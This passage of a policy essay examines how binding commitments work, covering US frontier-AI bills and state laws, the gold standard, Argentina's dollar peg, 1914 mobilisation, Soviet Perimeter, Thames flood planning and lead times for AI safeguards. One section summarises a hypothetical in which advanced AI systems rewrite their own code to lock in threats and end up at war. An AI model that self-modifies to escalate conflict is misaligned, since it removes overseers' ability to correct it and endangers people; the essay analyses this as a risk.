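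Ten days later, the government in effect blocked a model anyway. It used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that in practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock takes no firm view on whether the decision was wise, but objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise and used powers designed for other purposes, without due process for the company.

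The episode shows that a president's promise of restraint can be as weak as a promise to regulate. A developer reading the June order might have concluded that it could release a model without permission. But the order did not rule out using other powers, and even if it had, Trump could have changed it.

### Two bills in Congress

A statute could make both kinds of promise more credible. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to regular audits. It would also establish CAISI in law, give it $100 million a year and empower it to license auditors. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but notes that it is unclear about what happens if an auditor finds a company's safeguards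 inadequate.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the central parts as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill's requirements increase with the size of the developer. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, including one that a company used only internally. A provisional suspension could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding of danger. Violations could bring fines of up to $10 million a day.

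The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. Companies would then know more about what the government could do to them, and the public would know that someone had the power to act.

A hostile administration could still choose not to carry out much of the act, because the official in charge would have no fixed term and the bill provides no money for the office. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

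### Attempts to override state law

States have passed AI laws that a president cannot revoke. Opponents want Congress to override (preempt) these laws because they fear companies will face fifty different sets of rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result alone. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Only Congress or the courts can override those laws, and the next president could dissolve the group.

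The two bills offer federal rules in exchange for overriding some state laws. The Great American AI Act would have overridden for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Bullock thinks this would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do good, because courts would probably apply it to much more than the three state laws on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would override only state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but with no end date.

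Preemption would make AI safety regulation depend more on one administration. At present, if a president neglects AI safety, California can still enforce its own law. If Congress replaced that law with a federal one and a later president did not enforce the federal law, the states could not step in. The FRONTIER Act also lacks a clause tying its ban on state laws to the federal duties, so the ban might survive even if a court struck down the duties. Congress could reduce both risks by letting state laws take effect again whenever the federal duties are not in force.

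### How far do state laws hold companies to their word?

Three state laws turn parts of a company's safety framework into legal duties.

| Law | In force | What it adds to a published framework |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Reports of serious incidents within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, and a state office that can write detailed rules |
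| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

SB 53 requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If the developer breaks its framework or makes a false statement about its compliance, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. According to Bullock, the transparency provisions of the New York and Illinois laws are substantially identical.

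But the company still writes the framework. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies with the California law by publishing a bare document describing its safety practices in general terms. The law sets no minimum standard that would force xAI to match its competitors. New York's office might demand more detail, although Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. In Illinois, companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their clients, and sees little except the fear of a lawsuit to restrain them.

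A company can also rewrite its framework without the state's permission, even to weaken a safeguard. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change. Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53. A developer can keep its most demanding promises out of the framework that the state can enforce.

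The law mainly deters a company from breaking its framework secretly. A breach could lead to a fine, while a company that openly revises its framework and explains why risks only a loss of trust. The fine is small for a large developer, since a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. It would be a serious deterrent only if the state could prove many separate violations, or if a finding against the company led customers, investors or other governments to impose larger penalties.

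## When does a rigid commitment make failure worse?

Biden's executive order, the chip rule and Anthropic's promise to pause all turned out to be easy to undo, but other commitments have done harm because they were too rigid. Any fixed rule leads to some worse decisions when the right action varies from case to case, and some rules turn a moderate loss into a disaster. Most of the evidence for this comes from currencies and war.

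### Leaving gold late

Under the gold standard, governments promised to exchange their currency for a fixed amount of gold. The promise discouraged them from printing too much money, since they might then run out of gold. In the Great Depression, the same promise stopped governments from expanding the money supply when their economies badly needed more money.

*Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (Eichengreen and Sachs, 1984) compared ten European countries between 1929 and 1935. Britain and the Nordic countries had devalued early. France and the Netherlands were still on the gold standard in 1935, and Belgium left it only that year. Germany and Italy relied on financial controls.

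Across ten countries, the line that best fitted the data was P = 153.9 − 0.69E, where E is the gold value of a country's currency in 1935 and P is its industrial production that year, both as percentages of their 1929 values. Britain's E was 59, for which the line predicts production 13 percent above the 1929 level. For a country that had not devalued, it predicts production 15 percent below that level. This relationship accounts for over half of the variation among the countries. Devaluation helped by making exports cheaper, by raising prices relative to wages so that production became more profitable, and by letting central banks cut interest rates.

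Eichengreen and Sachs note that devaluation came before recovery in every case, which is evidence against the idea that recovery made it easier to devalue. They also trace the choice of whether to devalue to the 1920s. France had repeated currency crises between 1922 and 1926, and its public and politicians would not consider devaluing until 1936. Memories of those crises had strengthened their commitment to a stable currency, even when it was doing harm.

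Ten countries are a small sample, and part of the gain came at the expense of neighbours, because countries that devalued drew gold from those that had not. Eichengreen and Sachs think every country could have gained if all had devalued together and expanded the money supply. Instead, countries left the gold standard one at a time, often in a crisis, and each departure made people wonder which country would be next.

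### Argentina's peg to the dollar

In April 1991, Argentina fixed its currency to the US dollar by law and required its central bank to back almost all the money it issued with foreign reserves. The currency was soon renamed the peso, with one peso worth one dollar. Several earlier attempts to control inflation had failed, but this one worked. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004), monthly inflation fell from 27 percent in February 1991 to 2.8 percent in May. Annual inflation fell below 10 percent in 1993, and the economy grew by nearly 6 percent a year from 1991 to 1998. A promise that was easier to break might not have achieved these results.

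The peg also encouraged people who earned pesos to borrow in dollars. De la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler (2003), in *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs*, explain that discouraging these loans would have suggested that the government doubted its own promise. As dollar debts grew, devaluation became more dangerous, which made the promise more believable. They compare this to the story that Hernán Cortés burned his ships so that his men could not turn back.

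From 1998, Argentina faced a series of shocks as foreign lending dried up, the dollar rose, and Brazil, its largest trading partner, devalued its currency. Argentina could not legally do the same, so its wages and prices had to fall instead, and they did so slowly, during a long recession. Public debt rose from 38 percent of annual output at the end of 1997 to 62 percent at the end of 2001.

Argentina's savers rushed to withdraw their money, and in December 2001 the government limited withdrawals and defaulted on its debt. In January it abandoned the peg of one peso to the dollar. By the end of 2002 a dollar cost 3.4 pesos, so a family with a $50,000 mortgage would have owed 170,000 pesos instead of 50,000. To protect borrowers, the government converted dollar loans into pesos at the old rate. It converted dollar deposits at 1.4 pesos to the dollar, which left banks and savers with heavy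 losses. Output fell by 11 percent in 2002, to nearly 20 percent below its 1998 level, and unemployment passed 20 percent.

The IMF's evaluators put most of the blame for Argentina's collapse on the combination of a rigid exchange rate and weak control of public spending. Argentina also had no plan for leaving the peg, which made the collapse worse. De la Torre and colleagues think it could have left existing contracts in dollars and let a new peso float for everything else. Some banks would still have failed, but the financial system might have survived.

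In 1999, IMF staff began to consider ways for Argentina to leave its dollar peg. They did not raise them with the government, partly because they feared that a leak would start a run on the peso. When leaving a commitment would do great damage, even discussing it can be dangerous. Anthropic's staff felt a similar pressure not to find that a model had crossed a threshold.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose keeping a promise could cost a government anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the government breaks the promise when keeping it would cost more than breaking it. The last two columns show what happens if the cost of keeping the promise can actually reach 200.

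| Cost of breaking the promise | Chance of a break | Average loss | Chance of a break, larger shocks | Average loss, larger shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 18 | 90% | 19 |
| 80 | 20% | 48 | 60% | 64 |

Raising the penalty for breaking the promise from 20 to 80 makes a break much less likely but increases the average loss by 30, so the extra credibility has to be worth at least 30. If the government has underestimated the shocks, the extra credibility has to be worth at least 45. A government that makes its promise harder to break is therefore also relying on its estimate of how bad the shocks can get.

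### Did railway timetables cause a war?

Before the First World War, the continental powers planned to mobilise millions of men by rail. According to HistoryNet, the German army had 56 corps, each of which needed 280 trains, or almost 16,000 in all. Expecting to fight both France and Russia, Germany planned to send seven of its eight armies against France first, through neutral Belgium. Its troops were to attack the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilising, which left little time for diplomacy.

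The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that such timetables "imposed" war on Europe's statesmen, as Ham recounts in *War by train timetable*. The most famous evidence is a conversation on 1 August 1914 between Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke. The Kaiser had received a message that seemed to mean France would stay neutral, though this turned out to be a misunderstanding, and he asked Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that this was impossible and would produce a disorganised mob without supplies.

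Many historians doubt that the timetables drove the decision to go to war. Herwig writes in *The Marne, 1914* that no government mentioned an inexorable timetable when it chose war. In *War Planning 1914*, Hamilton and Herwig attribute the war to small groups of leaders and how they judged threats. By 29 July, Moltke himself was pressing for mobilisation, and he accepted that France would probably join the war.

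*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents conflicting views on who was to blame for the First World War, but gives mobilisation timetables a small role. Dale Copeland argues that Germany's leaders preferred a European war in 1914 to one after Russia had rearmed, so the order of mobilisation matters little. Marc Trachtenberg thinks other governments reasoned in similar ways. He doubts that military plans overrode diplomacy, partly because the continental governments had hardly discussed what a settlement might contain.

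According to Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, Austria-Hungary could still halt or redirect its transport trains until the fifth day of mobilisation without losing much time. The Russian tsar cancelled a general mobilisation on 29 July 1914 and ordered it again the next day.

The plans probably did more to widen the war than to cause it. Once Germany decided to fight Russia, its only up-to-date plan began with an invasion of Belgium, which brought in Britain. The German staff had kept a plan for attacking in the east but stopped updating it in 1913. Hermann von Staab, who ran the army's railway department, argued after the war that he could have moved four armies east in ten days. He was defending his department's reputation, so he may have exaggerated. But Moltke never asked him, and his belief that the plan could not change may have mattered as much as any limit on the railways.

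### Retaliation without a decision

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine" buried deep underground. A computer would trigger it if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, and it would destroy all human life. The machine would make a threat of mutual destruction easier to believe, because nobody would have to choose to carry it out. Kahn thought it would be a very effective deterrent but rejected it, because if it ever failed it would kill too many people and give nobody a chance to intervene.

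The closest real system is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which its military tested in 1984 and put into service soon afterwards. Most of what outsiders know comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and engineers. They describe a system that was only partly automatic:

1. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis.
2. Sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether it could still reach the high command.
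3. If there had been explosions and the command was silent, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a protected bunker.
4. If they decided to act, rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

According to these accounts, Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but nobody outside the Russian military can confirm how it works today.

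Perimeter may have made a false alarm less dangerous. Leaders who knew their forces could retaliate after their deaths had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could do little to deter an attack.

Warning systems sometimes fail. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American displays show incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the warning was false. Suppose an automatic system had a 1 percent chance each year of retaliating against an attack that had not happened. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one false retaliation would be 39 percent. If people caught nine in ten of these errors, the chance would fall to 5 percent. But the same people might hesitate after a real attack, so the threat would be slightly less credible.

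AI could weaken this human check. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people usually do not know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain its assessment of a crisis is correct. An officer who could not examine the system's reasoning would have less basis for overruling it.

### Racing to commit first

A commitment can also go wrong because its maker rushed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, described this danger in a 2019 post, *The Commitment Races problem*. The post concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it worries enough about its reputation.

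In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other must swerve or crash. Each driver therefore wants to commit before the other does. If both throw away their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash. Agents in this position would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early, when it knows least.

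In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Both are reasonable definitions of fairness, but they can give different answers. When the systems meet years later, each treats the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into war.

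One objection is that systems this capable would foresee the problem. Kokotajlo replied that they might have to commit before they were wise enough to foresee it, because waiting gives the advantage to someone else. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He replied that an AI system could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code, and might care less about its reputation. He was not certain that the problem was serious, and nobody has yet observed such a race between advanced AI systems.

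Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a policy that discourages bullying but still allows a deal when agents disagree about what is fair. Suppose two agents are dividing 100, and one demands 60 when the other thinks 50 is fair. The second accepts with a probability just under 50/60, or 83 percent, so the first expects slightly less than 50 and gains nothing by demanding more. If both sincerely believe they deserve 55, the one that receives the demand thinks the other deserves only 45. It accepts with a probability just under 45/55, so they still reach a deal about 82 percent of the time.

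Kokotajlo is less confident than Yudkowsky that a good general solution exists. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could protect itself by making its own commitment before predicting the other side's behaviour. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thinks the method might keep a small conflict between two sides' demands from becoming a disaster.

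Commitments may be safer when they depend on each other, as in a pledge to slow down that binds neither company until both have signed. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, notes in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that AI systems might make conditional promises of this kind, but might also lock in incompatible demands. A conditional promise helps only if each side can read the other's promise correctly before its own becomes final.

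### When rigidity is most dangerous

Whether an error-prone trigger is acceptable depends on what it sets off. A central bank that raises interest rates because of bad data can cut them the next month, but a military can't recall a missile it launched by mistake. Pausing was worthwhile in the earlier false-alarm example because a mistaken pause does much less harm than a dangerous release, but that reasoning fails when the response is catastrophic. An unreliable trigger and an irreversible response are much more dangerous together than separately.

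A large shock does more damage when a commitment has no orderly exit. Britain could let the pound fall in 1931 because most British debts were in pounds. Because Argentina had debts in dollars, letting the peso fall ruined many borrowers or their banks. An exit does not have to be easy, since an easy one might have left Argentina with its old inflation. But someone has to work out beforehand who will bear the losses, without starting a panic.

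The currency cases are better evidence than the war cases, because economists can compare countries that kept similar promises for different lengths of time. The war cases show how a rigid plan could cause a disaster, but not how often this would happen. Historians still dispute the causes of the First World War, and no automatic system has ever launched a nuclear war.

Neither the gold standard cases nor the nuclear cases transfer directly to AI. Countries that left gold late lost years of growth but eventually recovered, so it is easy to conclude that they should have left sooner. But a developer that abandons a pause too soon might do irreversible harm. Pausing too long would usually be more like staying on gold, harmful but recoverable, unless a less careful rival gained a decisive lead in the meantime. The nuclear cases are most relevant to promises of attack, where a mistake could start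 the war that the promise was meant to prevent.

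## Can a plan fix in advance when it will change?

Argentina had no plan for leaving its peg to the dollar, and in 1914 the German army had only one up-to-date plan. Planners who expect surprises can instead write the changes into the plan beforehand, using a state-contingent rule that specifies which action to take under which conditions. Engineers who protect cities from flooding have good reason to write such rules, because a flood barrier can take decades to build and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise.

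### How an adaptive pathway works

An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of policies with stated signs for when to move from one to the next. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, explained how to design one and tried the method on a simplified version of a real problem, the management of a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water. The main steps are:

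1. Define success. For the lake, this meant no floods for 100 years, a water shortage no more than about once in ten years, and no harm to nature.
2. Test the present policy against a range of futures. In the Dutch scenarios, the sea rises by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the population falls to 12 million or grows to 24 million.
3. List the other possible policies and find the condition at which each would stop meeting the objectives. The date when this happens is the policy's "sell-by date", and it varies with the scenario.
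4. Draw a map of the routes from one policy to another. It looks like a metro map, with a terminus where a policy stops working and interchanges where planners can switch.
5. Choose a few preferred routes, and take any steps needed now to keep them open.
6. Choose signposts, which are the facts to watch, and triggers, which are the values that set off the next action.
7. Start the first actions and keep watching the signposts.

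The present policy for the lake would probably work for about 30 years, and small improvements would add about ten. The map also shows which choices rule out others. For example, if the Dutch installed huge pumps to keep the lake at its present level, they could no longer store extra water by letting the lake rise.

A trigger has to fire well before a policy's sell-by date, because the next policy takes time to prepare (the lead time). Haasnoot and colleagues say planners need to know the sell-by date only roughly, for example that it will probably come in 50 years but might come in 40 or 60. If the replacement takes 30 years to plan and build, a cautious planner has to choose it within 10 years, even though the old policy will probably last 50.

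Two older methods deal with the same uncertainty differently. In assumption-based planning, the planner starts with an existing plan, identifies the assumptions that would ruin it if they proved false, and chooses signposts that would show an assumption failing. For example, a company that pledged to pause on the assumption that it is a year ahead of its rivals would keep measuring that lead.

Robust decision making uses a computer to test possible actions against a very large number of futures. The planner looks for actions that work acceptably in most of them, and learns which conditions would make each action fail. Adaptive pathways put more emphasis on the order of the actions and when to switch between them.

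### London's flood defences

The best-known plan of this kind is Thames Estuary 2100, first published in 2012 by the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defences in England. The estuary's defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes. They include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates in east London that closes the river when a very high tide is coming.

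The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, uses ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. The agency reviews the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. It expects to change only the date by which the walls must reach the height set for each stage, not the height itself. Riverside landowners can therefore prepare for a wall of known height without knowing exactly when they will need it.

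The Thames Barrier needs maintenance between closures, so the Environment Agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year. Raising the walls upstream helps because higher tides can then pass through safely. But this will not be enough forever, and the agency has seven options for the end of the century, from upgrading the barrier to building a new one downstream with locks for ships. Until it chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. The two areas where it might build a new barrier cover 4 and 7 square kilometres, and land in the region is in great demand, so keeping the options open is expensive.

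The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes what changed after the first full review:

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Raise the walls downstream | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time to plan the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Choose an option for the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
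| Have that option working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Options | Two favourites | All still open |

The upstream date moved by 15 years largely because of a new computer model. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes how the model simulates many combinations of sea level, tides, storms and river flow to predict how often the barrier will close. The agency chose an earlier date for the barrier decision because it concluded that planning and construction would take longer than the 20 years it had allowed.

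Even the new dates may be too late. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates were closing more often than expected. A new barrier could take 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. If those figures are right, replacing the barrier on time would require a decision between 2020 and 2030, so a choice in 2040 would come 10 to 20 years too late.

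### Do such plans switch on time?

There is little evidence on whether a plan can fix in advance when it will change. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier warning that watching a single plan over time cannot prove that a planning method works, because there is no rival plan to compare it with. Most adaptive plans are also too recent to have reached an expensive change of course.

The Thames plan has managed to revise its dates, but it has not yet faced the harder test of paying for a new barrier. The Environment Agency found in its review that some of the dates were wrong and changed them, although it published the updated plan in April 2023 instead of 2022 as promised. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50 percent more than the 2012 estimate, and the latest reported figure for a new barrier alone is higher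 than that. After the review, the plan's advisory group asked the government for long-term funding and for legal force in local planning, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*. Without them, a future government could decline to pay even if a trigger fired on time.

It can also be hard to tell whether a trigger has been met. In the very wet winter of 2013–14, closures reached 50 for the first time. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014) reported that London's mayor called for a review of the city's defences. But the agency's limit of 50 a year is an average over several years, so one extreme winter did not count as reaching it. Using an average prevents false alarms, but the agency loses some lead time while it waits to see whether an unusual year is part of a trend. The flood scientist Hannah Cloke,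 quoted in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, thinks that winter should have been a wake-up call. She wants a decision on the barrier before 2040, and notes that the present one was completed 31 years after the flood that prompted it.

The event a plan is meant to prevent is usually a poor trigger for changing the plan. The Thames Barrier protects central London against a tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. If rising seas doubled that chance, the probability of seeing such a tide within 30 years would rise only from 3 to 6 percent, so people would probably not notice the change. Sea level is a better signpost because it changes steadily. At the mouth of the Thames estuary it rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. How to design a system that detects change in time was still an open question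 in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018).

Planners on the Colorado River did change course on time. In 2007 the US government and the states that share the river agreed to reduce water deliveries if forecasts showed Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, falling below set levels. In August 2021 the forecast fell below the first level, and the government announced cuts for the following year. The trigger worked, but the cuts were too small, and by June 2022 the government was asking for further savings at least three times as large.

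European governments ignored a trigger that was just as clear. Under the European Union's rules, a government whose budget deficit exceeded 3 percent of national output faced a series of steps that could end in fines. France and Germany both exceeded the limit, but in November 2003 the member states' finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. Everyone could see the breach, but the ministers who had to act on it represented governments that might soon want the same leniency.

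### The Federal Reserve's 6.5 percent threshold

Central banks make promises of this kind over shorter periods. By December 2012 the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) had held its main interest rate near zero for four years, and unemployment was still almost 8 percent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*, the Fed wanted to give businesses more confidence about how long low rates would last. But a promise of low rates can be time-inconsistent. Once businesses have borrowed and hired, the central bank may prefer to raise rates sooner than it promised, to prevent inflation.

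The Fed therefore tied its promise to published numbers. Retirement Income Journal's *Fed to Link Interest, Jobless Rates* reproduces the statement, in which the Fed "currently anticipates" a rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stays above 6.5 percent. The promise also held only while the Fed expected inflation one to two years ahead to be no higher than 2.5 percent. The Washington Times (2012) reported that Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, said 6.5 percent was only the point at which the Fed would consider raising rates. Like the minimum delay in the earlier AI release example, the threshold ruled out acting too early but left the Fed free to wait longer.

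In the Federal Reserve's projections that month, 13 of 19 policymakers expected the first interest rate rise in 2015. Unemployment then fell faster than they had forecast, partly because some people stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. By February 2014 it was 6.7 percent, but the economy was weaker than that rate suggested. In March the Fed dropped the threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information instead, adding that its intentions had not changed.

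The Fed kept its promise. Businesses that had borrowed because they expected low rates until unemployment fell to 6.5 percent got them for longer, since the Fed first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was about 5 percent. The Fed had chosen a poor measure of the economy's health, but it had promised only a minimum period of low rates, so the mistake did not force it to raise them too soon.

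The threshold gave people little idea of what would happen below 6.5 percent, and the new wording was vaguer still. The Fed now expected to keep rates near zero for a "considerable time" after it stopped buying bonds. One policymaker, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the change partly because he thought it would add to uncertainty. When a reporter asked the new chair, Janet Yellen, what "considerable time" meant, she suggested around six months, and share prices fell. The Fed ended up waiting about fourteen months after it stopped buying bonds to raise rates.

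### When must an AI trigger fire?

The barrier's problem, a long lead time and a deadline that moves closer, could be worse for AI. Suppose a safeguard takes 9 months to build, and a developer expects a dangerous ability to appear 12 months after a warning sign. If the developer starts work as soon as it sees the sign, it has 3 months to spare. But if progress then doubles in speed, the ability appears after 6 months and the safeguard is 3 months late.

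In general, let T be the number of months between the sign and the ability at the expected pace, s the actual pace as a multiple of the expected one, and L the lead time. The time to spare is T/s − L. To finish in time, the developer needs a sign for which T is at least s × L. The last two columns of the table are in months of progress at the expected pace.

| Pace of progress | Time until the ability appears | Result with the old trigger | T needed to finish just in time | T needed to have 3 months to spare |
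|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 12 months | 3 months to spare | 9 | 12 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 8 months | 1 month late | 13.5 | 18 |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 3 months late | 18 | 24 |

If progress doubles in speed, the developer has to act on a sign that appears at least 6 months of progress earlier than the old one, or 12 months earlier to keep its margin. For example, it might respond when a model can do part of a dangerous task with expert help, instead of waiting until one can do most of it alone.

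The time between tests also matters. If the developer tests every six months, it might see the sign six months late, and the safeguard would be three months late even at the expected pace. Testing every three months would leave just enough time. When Anthropic doubled the interval between its full evaluations to six months, its triggers therefore had to fire earlier.

Earlier signs are usually less reliable, so moving the trigger will cause more false alarms. The developer can reduce the cost of these false alarms by doing only the inexpensive work at the earlier sign. Suppose that design and hiring take 4 of the 9 months and cost little. If the developer finishes these at the earlier sign, only 5 months of work remain when the old trigger fires, and the safeguard is ready a month before the ability appears, even at double speed. The Environment Agency similarly secures land for a barrier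 that it may never build.

Waiting for a new law adds to the lead time. In 2024 the newsletter Transformer argued for setting up a legal framework in advance, because legislation might take 24 months after an AI model crossed a tripwire. If the developer in the example did nothing until the law passed, its safeguard would be ready 33 months after the warning sign. That would be 21 months late at the expected pace and 27 months late at double that pace.

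### Telling a planned switch from an excuse

Any developer that abandons a promise can say that circumstances have changed. Outsiders can judge that claim better if the developer published the conditions for a change beforehand, named who would decide whether they were met, gave its reasons publicly, and accepted limits on rewriting those conditions.

| | Conditions published beforehand | Who decides | Reasons given in public | Limits on rewriting |
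|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thames walls | Required heights and a limit on closures | The Environment Agency, with its partners | Published reviews | Heights stay the same, and dates move at regular reviews |
| Fed's low rates | Unemployment and expected inflation | The Fed's rate-setting committee | A statement, a news conference and recorded dissents | None, since the committee could change the wording at any meeting |
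| Anthropic's promise to pause | What a model can do, which was often hard to establish | Anthropic | A published explanation | None that outsiders could enforce |

Published conditions help only if people can check them, because triggers that nobody can verify are easy to dispute. The reason given for a change should also refer to those conditions. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it said that the policy as a whole had not worked as it had hoped, and it did not claim to be using its escape clause. This may have been a good reason, but the change was a new decision rather than a switch Anthropic had planned.

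The public tends to forgive a change of course that new information justifies, so a developer with no such information has a motive to invent some. This is harder to do when the plan names someone to judge whether a change is justified and that person has nothing to gain from the decision. The finance ministers of 2003 were named to decide, but they had a stake in the outcome because they were judging their peers.

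It also matters whom a rewritten trigger hurts. The Fed rewrote its promise before unemployment reached 6.5 percent, but borrowers who had relied on it were no worse off. Anthropic's change removed a protection that some people had relied on. A developer could therefore keep the right to tighten its triggers at any time but promise to give notice before weakening them. The notice period has to be longer than the warning the developer expects to have. In the lead-time example, a developer that had to give only six months' notice might do so when it saw the warning sign, and be free of its promise six months before the ability appeared. Twelve months' notice would prevent this at the expected pace.

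#### Conditional rules for AI since 2024

*Transformer*'s article supported a proposal from a group of prominent researchers for a blueprint that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to policy responses. The conditions could be abilities that a model shows or harms that it causes. The article described three views on who should enforce such rules:

- Companies should make their own promises voluntarily.
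- Governments should require companies to write promises and keep them, but leave the details to the companies.
- Governments should write the conditions themselves.

*Transformer* preferred the second approach because competition would tempt companies to ignore voluntary promises, and nobody yet knew enough to write specific tripwires into law. California took roughly this approach in SB 53, which requires a developer that rewrites its safety framework to give a public reason but hardly limits what the developer may change.

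Newer proposals give governments a larger role. Under the law Amodei outlined in November 2026, a company could not change the capability levels at which it must improve its safety and security, although someone would still have to define them. His separate waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, regardless of how long a safeguard takes to prepare. In the lead-time example, it would end at least six months before the safeguard was ready.

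The FRONTIER Act names the Secretary of Commerce to decide whether to suspend a model, and only Congress could change the test for doing so. A suspension takes little time to prepare, so its trigger can come late. But if a developer waited until the danger was imminent to start on a safeguard that takes nine months to build, the 45-day and 90-day suspensions would run out before it was finished, and the secretary would have to keep renewing the suspension until then.
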